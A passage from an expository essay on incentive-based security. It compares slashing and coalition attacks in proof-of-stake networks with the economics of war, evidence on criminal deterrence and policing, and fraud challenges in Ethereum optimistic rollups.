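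Chung and Liu-Zhang call the necessary share of voting power the monopoly threshold. It is the smallest share that lets any coalition holding it approve any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the ledger. The threshold depends on the network's design, but it is higher than the share needed just to create conflicting ledgers. For example, if each block needs signatures from two thirds of the stake, attackers with one third can create a conflict only by getting different honest validators to sign different blocks. Those honest validators may then insist on including the penalties. Attackers with two thirds can approve any block without anyone else's signature.

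In the model, validator *i* has a stake *s*ᵢ and gains ε from a successful attack:

*u*ᵢ = ε (if the attack succeeds) − *s*ᵢ (if *i* is slashed or cannot withdraw).

Some validators are honest and never register, while the rest are rational, and nobody knows in advance which are which. Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that following the plan is a Nash equilibrium for the rational validators, however many of them there turn out to be. Each of them earns

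0, if together they hold less than the monopoly threshold;

ε, if they hold at least that much.

The stake *s*ᵢ does not appear in the result, because nobody commits an offence below the threshold and nobody can carry out the punishment above it. Raising each stake from 100 coins to 10,000 would multiply Kannan and Deb's minimum bribe by a hundred, but it would not change this equilibrium, even if each attacker stood to gain only one coin. The contract involves no briber and only lets validators who are already willing to attack find one another.

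A designer might try to break up the coalition by paying informers. Chung and Liu-Zhang counter this by having each member leave a deposit, which the member forfeits if the network slashes anyone in the coalition. The deposit must cover what a member could earn by reporting all the others. With 100 validators and a reward of 5 coins for each one reported, it must be at least 495 coins, almost five times a stake of 100. The theorem still holds because the model includes no cost for tying up money, but rewards for informers could make a real coalition much harder to assemble.

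The network could also try to punish validators for registering. In another version of the construction, they register through anonymous accounts, so the punishment might fall on an honest validator. But anonymity also lets one validator open many accounts and make the coalition seem larger than it is, which gives the attackers the same problem that Douceur identified in open networks. Chung and Liu-Zhang solve this by requiring a deposit for each account of at least twice the expected gain. A validator can recover only one deposit, so extra accounts cost more than they can earn.

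### How much slashing can still deter

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. It has no transaction fees, everyone learns the result of the registration at once, and every later step finishes on time. Everyone staying honest is also an equilibrium in their construction, because a validator who registers when too few others do earns no more than one who stays honest. The theorem shows that looking for accomplices can be safe, but not that validators will do it.

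Slashing can still work against coalitions below the monopoly threshold, as it does in the protocol that Budish and colleagues designed. Penalties also discourage careless mistakes by validators, such as running the same key on two machines.

The model leaves out any fall in the coin's price, which could cost the attackers far more than they gain. Suppose a validator with 100 coins would gain 1 coin from the attack, but the price would fall by 40 per cent before the validator could sell. In a coalition made up entirely of such validators, every member would be better off if none of them had registered.

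Each of them may register anyway, because a small validator is unlikely to decide the outcome. If the others already hold enough voting power, the price will fall whatever this validator does, and registering earns it 1 coin. If its registration takes the coalition over the threshold, registering causes the fall and costs it the equivalent of 39 coins. Registering is worthwhile on average if the first case is more than 39 times as likely as the second, which could easily be true among thousands of small validators. A company with 30 per cent of the stake is much more likely to be decisive. Concentrated ownership therefore gives the largest owners more reason to refuse, unless they have bet against the currency, although it also means an attacker must recruit fewer people.

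Finally, people outside the consensus process can punish attackers who control it. Users might agree to continue from a copy of the ledger that removes the attackers' coins, and Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that this social slashing may be the only effective remedy. Kannan and Deb had already argued that a believable threat of it could replace automatic slashing. They noted, however, that newcomers can check signatures to confirm double-signing but have no comparable way to confirm that validators blocked payments. Users would also have to act before the attackers could withdraw their coins and sell them to people who had no part in the attack.

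## Wars fought despite their cost

Rulers relied on penalties to prevent attacks long before blockchains existed. They keep armies so that a neighbour would lose more than it gained by invading, and like the bank in Budish's comparison, they pay their guards whether or not anyone attacks. Critics of incentives point out that wars happen anyway, although both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring heavy losses. Whether this counts against incentives depends on why the two sides fight.

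### What Norman Angell predicted

In *The Great Illusion*, the newspaper manager Norman Angell (1910) argued that conquest no longer pays. He believed that the wealth of industrial countries rested on credit and contracts. A conqueror who seized property would destroy the confidence behind that credit and damage his own country's banks and businesses, while one who respected property would leave the wealth with its owners. When Germany annexed Alsace, for example, no individual German received any Alsatian's property. *Angell, Ralph Norman* (Ceadel, 2015) recounts the book's main example, in which German invaders take the gold in the Bank of England and lose a thousand times as much in the financial collapse that follows.

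Many people think 1914 proved Angell wrong because they misread his book as claiming that war had become impossible (Wyne, 2014, *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*). In the 1913 edition, Angell wrote that it is "not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits", and in a letter that March he called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely". He was less careful in 1914, when he remarked, "There will never be another war between European powers" (cited in Wyne, 2014).

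The First World War showed that high costs are not enough to keep the peace. It did not refute Angell's main claim that war is futile, since a futile war can still be likely. Angell expected wars to continue until the public understood that conquest brought no benefit, so his argument depended both on the payoffs and on people knowing them.

### Why some deal should beat war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states go to war even when they understand the costs. If both sides can foresee the likely result, they could agree to it in advance and avoid the costs of fighting.

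Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1. On average, war is worth

A: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

B: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. So both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ are the two sides' costs, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*ᴬ to *p* + *c*ᴮ. Its width equals the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

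Saying that A expected to gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. A might expect a worthwhile 0.5 from fighting, but a 60–40 split would give it 0.6 without a war. Fearon's result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the two sides can divide the territory as finely as they like.

### Secrets and bluffs

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, B thinks it would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A will insist on at least 0.7 of the territory and B on at least 0.5, which adds up to more than the whole. They could correct their estimates by sharing what they know, but may have good reasons not to.

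Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even, provided that Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. Fearon argues that they could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed a simple announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

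States can also fight when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose A does not know how much B fears war. There is a 60 per cent chance that war would cost B 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that it would cost only 0.1. A can safely demand 0.7 of the territory, which B would accept in either case. If A demands 0.9 instead, B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. The larger demand is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

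to A on average, so A makes it despite a 40 per cent chance of war. B could tell A that its costs are low, but it would have reason to say so either way, and A would learn nothing.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can make a warning more convincing by mobilising troops, because a bluffer would hesitate to risk war, but mobilising also makes war more likely. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) report some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, when neither side clearly understands what the other will not tolerate.

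### Promises that nobody can enforce

States may fight even when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose the territory yields 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a war keeps everything it yields from then on. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. B would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but A is growing stronger, and next year that probability will fall to 0.2.

Next year B could expect only 0.1 from fighting, so A will be able to demand 0.9. Even if A gives B everything this year, peace is worth only 1.1 to B over the two years. Attacking now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, so B attacks.

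Both would prefer an agreement that gave B 0.8 each year. B would receive 1.6 instead of 1.5, and A 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it can expect from war. But A would have a strong incentive to break the agreement next year, and B knows it. Fearon emphasises that B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it fears a later invasion. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

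A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose that, in the original territory example, A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of the territory, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.55, so no division prevents an attack. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. In July 1914 Europe's leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. Smaller first-strike advantages are more common, and they leave less room for a deal than there would be without them.

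### Prizes that two sides cannot share

Only one prince can hold a throne, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take Spain's. If A and B were fighting over such a prize, A would have to receive either none of it (0) or all of it (1), and neither value lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. States could also draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the throne would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both would prefer it to war.

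Powell (2006) argues that the problem with prizes of this kind is also one of keeping promises. If B loses the lottery, it receives nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.3. B therefore has a reason to ignore the result, and A may refuse to rely on the lottery.

### Unchecked leaders, glory and misjudgment

The economist Christopher Blattman lists five causes of war in *Why We Fight* (2022). Two of them, uncertainty and promises that nobody can enforce, also appear in Fearon's account. The other three are leaders who are not accountable for the harm war does, aims other than wealth or territory, and mistaken beliefs.

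A ruler may keep the benefits of a war while other people do the fighting. Suppose A's ruler bears none of the cost of war and expects the war to bring emergency powers worth 0.15. War is then worth 0.75 to the ruler, more than the 0.7 that B would concede. Fearon leaves such rulers out of his model but considers them very important in practice.

Revenge, status and religious duty can have the same effect, because a peaceful deal may not provide them. In the example, the bargaining range disappears if the satisfaction A gets only from fighting is worth more than 0.2, the two sides' combined costs. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn, Leucht and Voth, 2022) measured the effect of status on more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. When the armed forces' daily bulletin praised a pilot, his former comrades shot down more aircraft. Among them, average pilots gained few extra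 victories and died at a higher rate. The study concerns behaviour during a war, but it shows that recognition can lead people to accept a greater risk of death.

Misjudgment differs from lacking information. Two staffs of military analysts with the same reports might still reach different conclusions because they are overconfident or the problem is too complicated. Blattman also describes how people assume that opponents see a dispute as they do, or wrongly attribute the worst motives to them.

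These causes are often present without a war. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. Even with an accurate model of the payoffs, an analyst may therefore learn only that a war is possible.

### Which premises these causes violate

An incentive guarantee rests on four premises, and most causes of war violate one of the first two. These are that the model lists every gain and loss, and that participants know their payoffs and act on them.

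| Cause of war | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Leaders who escape the costs | The model lists all gains and losses |
| Revenge, status or ideology | The model lists all gains and losses |
| Secrets and bluffs | Participants know the payoffs |
| Misjudgment | Participants know the payoffs and act on them |
| Promises that nobody can enforce | None |
| Prizes that two sides cannot share | None, if Powell is right |

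In the two-year example, A and B know all the payoffs, act separately and choose sensibly, and there is no penalty for breaking a promise. A correct calculation predicts war, and the states would need an outside enforcer to avoid it.

A network designer could find a problem of this kind by studying the network's rules. Smart contracts also offer a remedy that states usually lack, because they can hold deposits and pay them out only to those who keep their word. But attackers can also use these contracts to make promises to one another, as in Zhang and colleagues' bribery scheme.

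### Whether trade prevents war

Trade should make war less attractive because fighting interrupts it. If lost trade raised each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.2 in Fearon's first example, the bargaining range would widen from 0.5–0.7 to 0.4–0.8. But A could then demand 0.8 because B would have more to lose from war. Trade can therefore make a deal easier to find but also encourage threats.

Studies disagree on whether trade reduces conflict between states. *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) examined pairs of states from 1950 to 1985, mainly neighbours and pairs that included a major power, and found that those that traded more, relative to the size of their economies, had fewer military disputes. *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) examined 1870 to 1938 and found that moderate trade reduced disputes while very extensive ties increased them. The studies also measured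 dependence differently, as Barbieri compared trade between two countries with their total trade, whereas Oneal and Russett compared it with national income.

It is also hard to tell whether trade reduces conflict or conflict reduces trade, because countries that expect to fight may trade less. Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny (2004), in *Trade Still Follows the Flag*, estimated the two effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* that trade still reduced conflict once the analysis properly accounted for countries' size and distance from each other.

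*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that their trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country that trades with many others loses less by fighting one of them.

### Europe's trade with Russia

European governments had long hoped that trade would encourage Russia to cooperate, an idea Germans called *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. In 2020 the European Union accounted for about 37 per cent of Russia's trade in goods, and in 2021 Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the EU's gas imports. Russia nevertheless launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

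Several premises seem to have failed together. Vladimir Putin wrote in 2021 that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests an aim that trade figures do not measure, and few people in Russia could hold him to account for the costs of the war. Russia's leaders also misjudged those costs. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) found that the Russian plan allowed ten days for the invasion.

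Most of the trade at risk was with countries that Russia was not invading, so the trade could deter Russia only if those countries were willing to give it up. They imposed heavy sanctions but could not quickly replace Russian energy. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that Russia earned €93 billion from fossil fuel exports in the first 100 days of the war, and that the EU bought 61 per cent of them. Europe's dependence may have led Russia to expect a weaker response. The invasion shows that a government may go to war despite putting a large part of its trade at risk, though one case cannot show that trade never prevents wars.

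### How often military threats work

Deterrence means convincing a possible attacker that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, distinguish between general deterrence, which keeps a state from seriously considering a challenge, and immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a specific one. Most of the statistical dispute is about cases where a state threatens to defend another country.

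Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, examined 54 attempts to deter an attack on another country between 1900 and 1980. Threats worked more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with the threatened country and when the local balance of forces favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no consistent difference. In their later set of 58 crises, deterrence succeeded in 34, or 59 per cent.

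Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of these cases as genuine attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes among them. In most of the cases they rejected, they saw too little evidence that one side seriously intended to attack or that the other intended to resist. Researchers have disagreed even about famous crises. Huth and Russett count the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 as a success for American deterrence, while George and Smoke had earlier counted it as a failure.

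Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that both sides drew their evidence from crises, which begin only after general deterrence has failed. For example, if 100 governments were tempted to attack a neighbour, the neighbours' armies might deter 90 of them. The other ten would be unusually determined, and further warnings might stop only two. Deterrence would then have prevented 92 of 100 attacks, but a researcher who studied only the crises would see two successes in ten.

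By the same reasoning, the most believable warnings may fail most often, because a government that challenges an opponent who is likely to fight must want the prize very badly. By removing cases in which the threats were not serious, Lebow and Stein would have been left with the most determined challengers. The low success rate they found is therefore compatible with armies preventing many wars. Cases of attacks on networks have a similar bias because they omit people whom the penalties deterred.

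Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, built a statistical model that follows the attacker's and defender's decisions in sequence and allows each side to have private information about its payoffs. They concluded that the balance of forces, nuclear weapons, alliances and trade influence these decisions, contrary to many earlier findings.

### Wars that did not happen

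Blattman warns against studying only the disputes that turned violent, because most rivals find ways to avoid fighting. The Correlates of War project, which compiles historical data on conflict, lists more than 2,000 military disputes between states since 1816 but only 95 wars up to 2007, so by this rough measure fewer than one dispute in 20 became a war. In March 2022, for instance, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan, which demanded an explanation but did not retaliate.

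The case for deterrence is strongest for nuclear weapons. If A and B would each lose as much in a war as the whole territory is worth, each would rather surrender all of it than fight. But the scale of those losses makes some threats hard to believe, because a government would be reluctant to risk its own destruction over a small piece of land.

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Some have fought on a smaller scale, as India and Pakistan did during four days of missile and drone strikes in May 2025. This record makes a high yearly risk of nuclear war unlikely. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would have been only about 2 per cent. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, that chance would have been 46 per cent. Even this lower risk adds up to about 63 per cent over a century.

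## Crimes committed despite the penalty

Wars are too rare to show precisely how often the threat of retaliation prevents them, but crimes are common and police and courts record them. Researchers can therefore compare how many people offend before and after a penalty changes. They have found that penalties reduce crime but do not eliminate it. Whether an open network could tolerate a similar result depends on how much its attackers resemble ordinary criminals and how much damage a single attacker can do.

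### Becker's model

Economists usually start from the model in Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that people offend when they expect crime to leave them better off than any other use of their time. Criminals in this model have ordinary motives but face different costs and benefits from other people. Budish draws on the model when comparing Bitcoin with a bank that has guards but no police.

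Let *Y* be the gain from a crime, *p* the probability of conviction and *f* the punishment, converted into money. On average, the crime is worth

*Y* − *pf*.

Suppose a theft brings in 100 and the fine is 1,000. With a 5 per cent chance of paying the fine, the thief makes an average profit of 100 − 50 = 50. The theft breaks even at 10 per cent, and at 20 per cent the thief loses 100 on average. The thief must be both caught and convicted to be fined, so if police catch 20 per cent of thieves and courts convict only a quarter of those, the chance of paying is 5 per cent.

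A profit of 50 may still not make the theft worthwhile, because the thief could have spent the time earning money honestly. Higher wages can therefore reduce theft even if policing stays the same.

In this calculation, doubling the fine to 2,000 has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction from 5 to 10 per cent, since either reduces the average profit to zero. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the size of the fine. In the model, this would mean that offenders enjoy risk, because people who enjoy risk are deterred less by a rare, heavy fine than by a more frequent, lighter one with the same average cost.

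Thieves have to estimate *p* themselves, and they decide based on that estimate. A thief who faces a 20 per cent chance of conviction but believes it is 5 per cent expects to make 50, and so steals. Someone who makes the opposite mistake does not steal, although stealing would have been profitable.

### Whether harsher punishment works

Early studies compared crime and imprisonment across American states. They could not distinguish people whom the threat of prison had deterred from people who were already in prison and unable to offend. They also could not tell whether punishment had changed the crime rate or the crime rate had changed punishment. Nagin (2017), in *Deterrence*, selects five later studies as convincing:

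| Threat of harsher punishment | Comparison | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A short jail term for not paying a court fine | Random assignment to different methods of collecting fines | Many more people paid |
| At least 25 years in prison for a third serious felony in California | People with two such convictions and people tried twice but convicted of only one | About 20% fewer arrests |
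| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | Juveniles in Richmond, and similar cities | None apparent |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Offending just before and just after the 18th birthday | Tiny, and possibly due to chance |
| Adult courts for young men across the United States | Young men's reports before and after reaching adult age | No convincing change |

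In the last of these studies, young men noticed the harsher law. Their average estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but how often they said they committed crimes did not clearly change.

Nagin concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. One reason may be that people can lose a job or their family's respect after an arrest, whatever sentence the court later imposes. The success of short jail terms for unpaid fines suggests that punishment still has to hurt, but making a long sentence longer deters few additional crimes. California's three-strikes law did reduce offending, although keeping people in prison for 25 years probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

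The evidence on the death penalty, which would seem to be the best test of whether severity deters crime, is too poor to settle the question. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of American research and concluded that none of it showed whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or leaves them unchanged. Some of the studies found that executions saved many lives, and others found that they increased the number of murders.

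The committee's main objection was that no study had accounted for the severity of the alternative to execution, usually a very long prison sentence. Researchers had also guessed at how potential murderers judge the risk of execution. States had executed only 15 per cent of the people sentenced to death since 1976, and courts had overturned many of the other sentences, so even a well-informed researcher would find the risk hard to calculate. The committee stressed that its conclusion did not mean the death penalty has no effect, and it did not assess other punishments.

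### What people know about the risk

A change in the law can influence people's calculations only if they learn about it. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, tested people's knowledge of punishment by telephoning 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties. They asked how likely, severe and quick punishment was for murder, robbery, assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official records.

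People in counties with tougher punishment generally did not believe that punishment was tougher. Of 20 estimates, two showed perceptions rising with actual punishment, one showed them falling, and 17 showed no statistically significant relationship. Even if there were no relationship, about one estimate in 20 would normally appear significant by chance. A later analysis, *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022), also found little connection between perceived and actual punishment.

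Most of the people Kleck and colleagues interviewed presumably had no plans to rob anyone, and so had little reason to follow their county's conviction rate. Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* reviews evidence that people know the legal penalties imperfectly but notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. For example, a driver who speeds to work every day may soon learn where the police have put a new camera.

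Offenders can be badly informed. *The Deterrence Hypothesis and Picking Pockets at the Pickpocket's Hanging* (Anderson, 2002) found that 76 per cent of active criminals, and 89 per cent of the most violent, either saw no risk of being caught or did not know the likely punishment. Raising a fine from 1,000 to 2,000 would not deter someone who expected never to pay it.

Anderson's figures describe people whom the law had failed to deter. They omit anyone who decided against a crime for fear of prison, much as studies of international crises omit the attacks that armies prevented. The figures therefore show why many offenders ignore penalties, but not how many other people the penalties deter.

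The paper's title refers to nineteenth-century England, where more than 220 crimes carried the death penalty and pickpockets worked the crowds at public hangings, as Macmillan's *Making Incentives Matter in the Face of Risk and Uncertainty* recounts. Despite appearances, the pickpockets may have been calculating as Becker's model describes, because a large crowd watching the gallows offered plenty of pockets and few people looking at them.

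### Whether more police reduce crime

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviewed some twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that police and attractive legal jobs reduce crime, but far less evidence that severe sentences do. In a separate analysis of American cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary estimated that 10 per cent more police reduce the total cost of crime by about 5 per cent, with a larger effect on violent crime than on property crime. UCLA Luskin's *Weisburst on Impact of Expanding Police Forces* describes another team's study of 242 American cities over 38 years, which found that hiring 10 to 17 officers prevented about one murder a year. Each additional officer also made seven to 22 more arrests for minor offences such as possessing drugs.

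Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, which can make it look as if police cause crime. Researchers therefore look for changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate. In September 1944, German occupiers arrested Denmark's entire police force. Robbery and other street crime rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on patrols, changed less. In Washington, police presence near the National Mall reportedly rose by half during terrorism alerts in 2002 and 2003, and crime there fell. In Dallas, Weisburd used the locations of patrol cars to study what happened when officers left their usual areas to answer calls elsewhere. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) reports that crime in an area rose 7 per cent when police presence there fell 10 per cent.

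The location of police matters as well as their number. About 3 per cent of addresses and intersections in Minneapolis produced half of all calls to the police. When researchers assigned twice as many patrols to a random selection of these places, calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. *Police Infrastructure, Police Performance, and Crime* (Facchetti, 2025) studies spending cuts that closed more than 70 per cent of police stations without changing the size of the force. Violent crime rose and stayed higher where the closures left the nearest station farther away.

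Another test came in August 2025, when President Trump sent about 2,000 National Guard troops into Washington, more than the city had active police officers. In *Do Military Deployments Reduce Crime?*, Gonzalez (2026) compared 25 police areas where troops or federal agents had appeared with 274 areas outside the city, adjusting for usual seasonal changes. Together, the 25 areas had about five fewer robberies, 44 fewer thefts and 20 fewer vehicle thefts each week. Murders and burglaries did not detectably change, and assaults with dangerous weapons rose by about three a week, although that increase was less certain.

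The troops may have reduced theft partly by keeping people at home. Restaurant bookings and public transport use fell, which left thieves with fewer people to rob, and Gonzalez could not separate this effect from deterrence. The first 30 days of the deployment cost about $90 million and prevented crimes worth an estimated $6.45 million.

Battistin, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Washington, D.C.'s crime decline and its lessons for American policing*, found that opportunistic property crime fell by 24 per cent in the first six months of the troop deployment, with no measurable effect on violent crime. Because the troops could not arrest anyone, any deterrent effect came from thieves believing they were more likely to be caught, which fits Becker's model. Yet about three quarters of the opportunistic property crime remained after the number of people in uniform had more than doubled.

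Some researchers doubt that hiring more officers is the best way to reduce crime. In the University of Cincinnati's *To Hire or Not to Hire* (2016), the criminologist John Eck calls it a likely waste of money and argues that police strategy matters far more. Battistin and colleagues take a similar view because crime in Washington fell sharply after 2023, even though the city had far fewer officers on patrol than before the pandemic. They attribute the drop to more deliberate enforcement, such as drug raids and traffic stops, but think the earlier loss of officers partly explains the 2023 peak.

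Kleck later found that residents of counties with more police thought arrest was slightly less likely, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*. If people do not notice how many police their county has, it is hard to see how hiring more could deter them. Nagin's view that officers prevent crime mainly by standing guard, rather than by making arrests afterwards, may explain this. An officer outside a shop can deter a thief who knows nothing about the county's arrest rate.

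### Why some crime is acceptable

Becker expected some crime to remain, and did not think a government should try to eliminate it. If deterrence were the only aim, the authorities could raise the chance of conviction close to 100 per cent and make every punishment exceed the gain. But police, courts and prisons cost money, so Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted".

Suppose a city has 1,000 thefts a year, each causing $1,000 of harm. Spending $100,000 on patrols would prevent 500 thefts and save $500,000. Another $100,000 would prevent 150 more and save $150,000. If a third $100,000 would prevent only 50 and save $50,000, the city does better to stop at $200,000 and accept the remaining 350 thefts a year. Shops can cover these losses by raising prices or buying insurance.

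This reasoning works because each theft does limited damage. Suppose penalties deter 95 per cent of the people who would otherwise offend. In a city with 20,000 would-be shoplifters, the other 5 per cent commit 1,000 thefts. Now suppose 20 people are able to carry out a majority attack on a ledger, each attack would succeed, and the penalty deters each person with the same 95 per cent probability. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is

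1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

Suppose 20 people could attack a network and each decides independently. To keep the chance that any of them attacks to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to deter each one with a probability of about 99.95 per cent. A penalty that works well against shoplifting could therefore be too weak to protect a network that a single successful attack would ruin.

Attackers may not decide independently, because they can all read the same slashing rules and follow the same markets. A penalty that deters one may therefore deter all of them, but a change in those markets could make an attack profitable for all of them at once. Cities rarely have this problem because would-be thieves differ in their skills, wages and fear of prison, so a small change in the penalty affects only some of them.

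Becker asked how many offenses a society should permit. If one attack would destroy a network, its users should permit none, but they may be unable to afford enough protection, as in Kroll and colleagues' game between Auric and Bond.

One majority attack does not always ruin a ledger. Ethereum Classic kept operating after four of them. Exchanges can respond by waiting for more blocks before crediting a deposit. Permanent damage is more likely if the attacker wants to destroy the currency and can afford to keep attacking.

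Many offences on open networks are closer to theft than to a majority attack because each does only a little damage. A validator may go offline through carelessness, or a member of a backup group may delete someone else's file. Designers can let other validators take over or keep spare copies of files. Incentives suit such offences well because a network can survive the ones they fail to prevent.

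### Punishing an anonymous attacker

Criminal law can impose losses much larger than anything the offender owns, while slashing can take only the stake. Becker counts the cost of prison as lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom. Suppose an attack would bring in 100, and prison would be as bad for the attacker as losing 1,000. A 20 per cent chance of prison would then be an expected loss of 200, which is more than the attack would bring in. But an anonymous validator with a stake of 60 would still gain 40 even if slashing were certain.

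Prison also stops people from offending again while they are inside. A network can confiscate an attacker's coins, but it cannot prevent the same person from returning with new coins under another name. Proof-of-work networks do not confiscate anything, and the miner who attacked Ethereum Classic on 31 July 2020 attacked it again six days later.

Arrest brings shame and may end a career, and Nagin suggests that such losses can exceed the official punishment. An attacker whom nobody can identify avoids these losses, but a large company that runs validators under its own name may have more to lose than its slashed coins. Some anonymous attackers may also reveal themselves when they collect their money through exchanges, which often know who their customers are.

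Making honest work more attractive can also discourage crime, according to the research on jobs. Proof-of-stake networks can do this by paying validators more, at the expense of the people who use or hold the currency. In Budish's model, higher pay doesn't work for miners because of free entry.

A network can punish double-signing without a detective or a trial, which gives slashing one advantage over the police. If the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, slashing should be a strong deterrent, provided the penalty exceeds the attacker's gain. Criminologists mostly study penalties that meet this condition, because a thief usually loses far more by going to prison than the stolen goods are worth. A penalty smaller than the gain fails even when it is certain. Punishment may also be uncertain in the worst attacks, when a large enough coalition can block its own punishment.

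### Attackers who plan

Most attacks on ledgers take more preparation than stealing a phone. In a later lecture, Becker pointed out that criminals invest in weapons and planning, and that rational ones would spend up to the amount they expected to steal. Whoever attacked Ethereum Classic in July 2020, for example, rented machines and prepared for days. Someone who does this has probably compared the cost with the likely gain. Anderson's survey of ordinary offenders may have little bearing on such a person.

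A network's penalties are also easier to learn than a county's. The slashing rules are public, and a validator can calculate exactly how much it would lose by double-signing. Kleck and colleagues' finding that people misjudge punishment therefore applies less to validators. If the penalty exceeds everything an attacker could gain, a careful planner is more likely than an impulsive thief to notice this and stay away.

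Weak penalties are also less useful against attackers who plan carefully. Thieves in Washington may have avoided soldiers who had no power to arrest them, but someone planning to spend millions of dollars on an attack would check whether the threat was real. They would also look for a way around it, such as a short position large enough to cover the lost stake. Designers can learn little from ordinary crime rates about how often this happens, since most of the evidence concerns robbery, theft and assault. Even when Denmark's police disappeared in 1944, fraud, the offence most like a planned attack on a ledger, increased less than street crime.

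## Protection that does not depend on what participants want

A large enough outside stake can outweigh any fixed penalty, so some designers try to build networks that stay safe whatever their participants want. They come closest to succeeding when the task is a calculation that others can check. Ethereum's rollups are a good test because some rely on rewards for checking and others on cryptographic proof.

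### Two ways to check a rollup

Ethereum's main ledger is slow and expensive, partly because thousands of computers repeat every calculation. A rollup processes payments on a separate network and records the results on the main ledger. *A Rollup Comparison Framework* (Gorzny and Derka, 2024) explains that a rollup periodically publishes its transactions together with a state root, a short fingerprint of all its account balances. A smart contract on the main ledger holds the users' coins and pays withdrawals according to the latest state root it has accepted.

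Suppose 10,000 people keep one coin each in a rollup. A dishonest operator could publish a state root for a ledger in which the operator owns all 10,000 coins, and then withdraw them. The contract cannot detect this from the state root alone, and repeating all the payments on the main ledger would defeat the purpose of the rollup.

In an optimistic rollup, the contract accepts a state root unless someone challenges it in time. The operator puts down a deposit and posts the root. Bob can recompute it from the published transactions, and if he gets a different result, he puts down his own deposit and challenges the operator. In a simple version of the dispute, they divide the calculation in half, find the half in which they first disagree, and divide that half again. For a calculation of a trillion steps, about 40 divisions isolate a single step, which the contract then carries out itself.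 The loser forfeits their deposit, and Bob receives a reward if he was right.

Most optimistic rollups allow seven days for challenges, according to L2BEAT, a research group that monitors rollups. A longer period makes fraud easier to catch, but users then have to wait longer to withdraw their coins.

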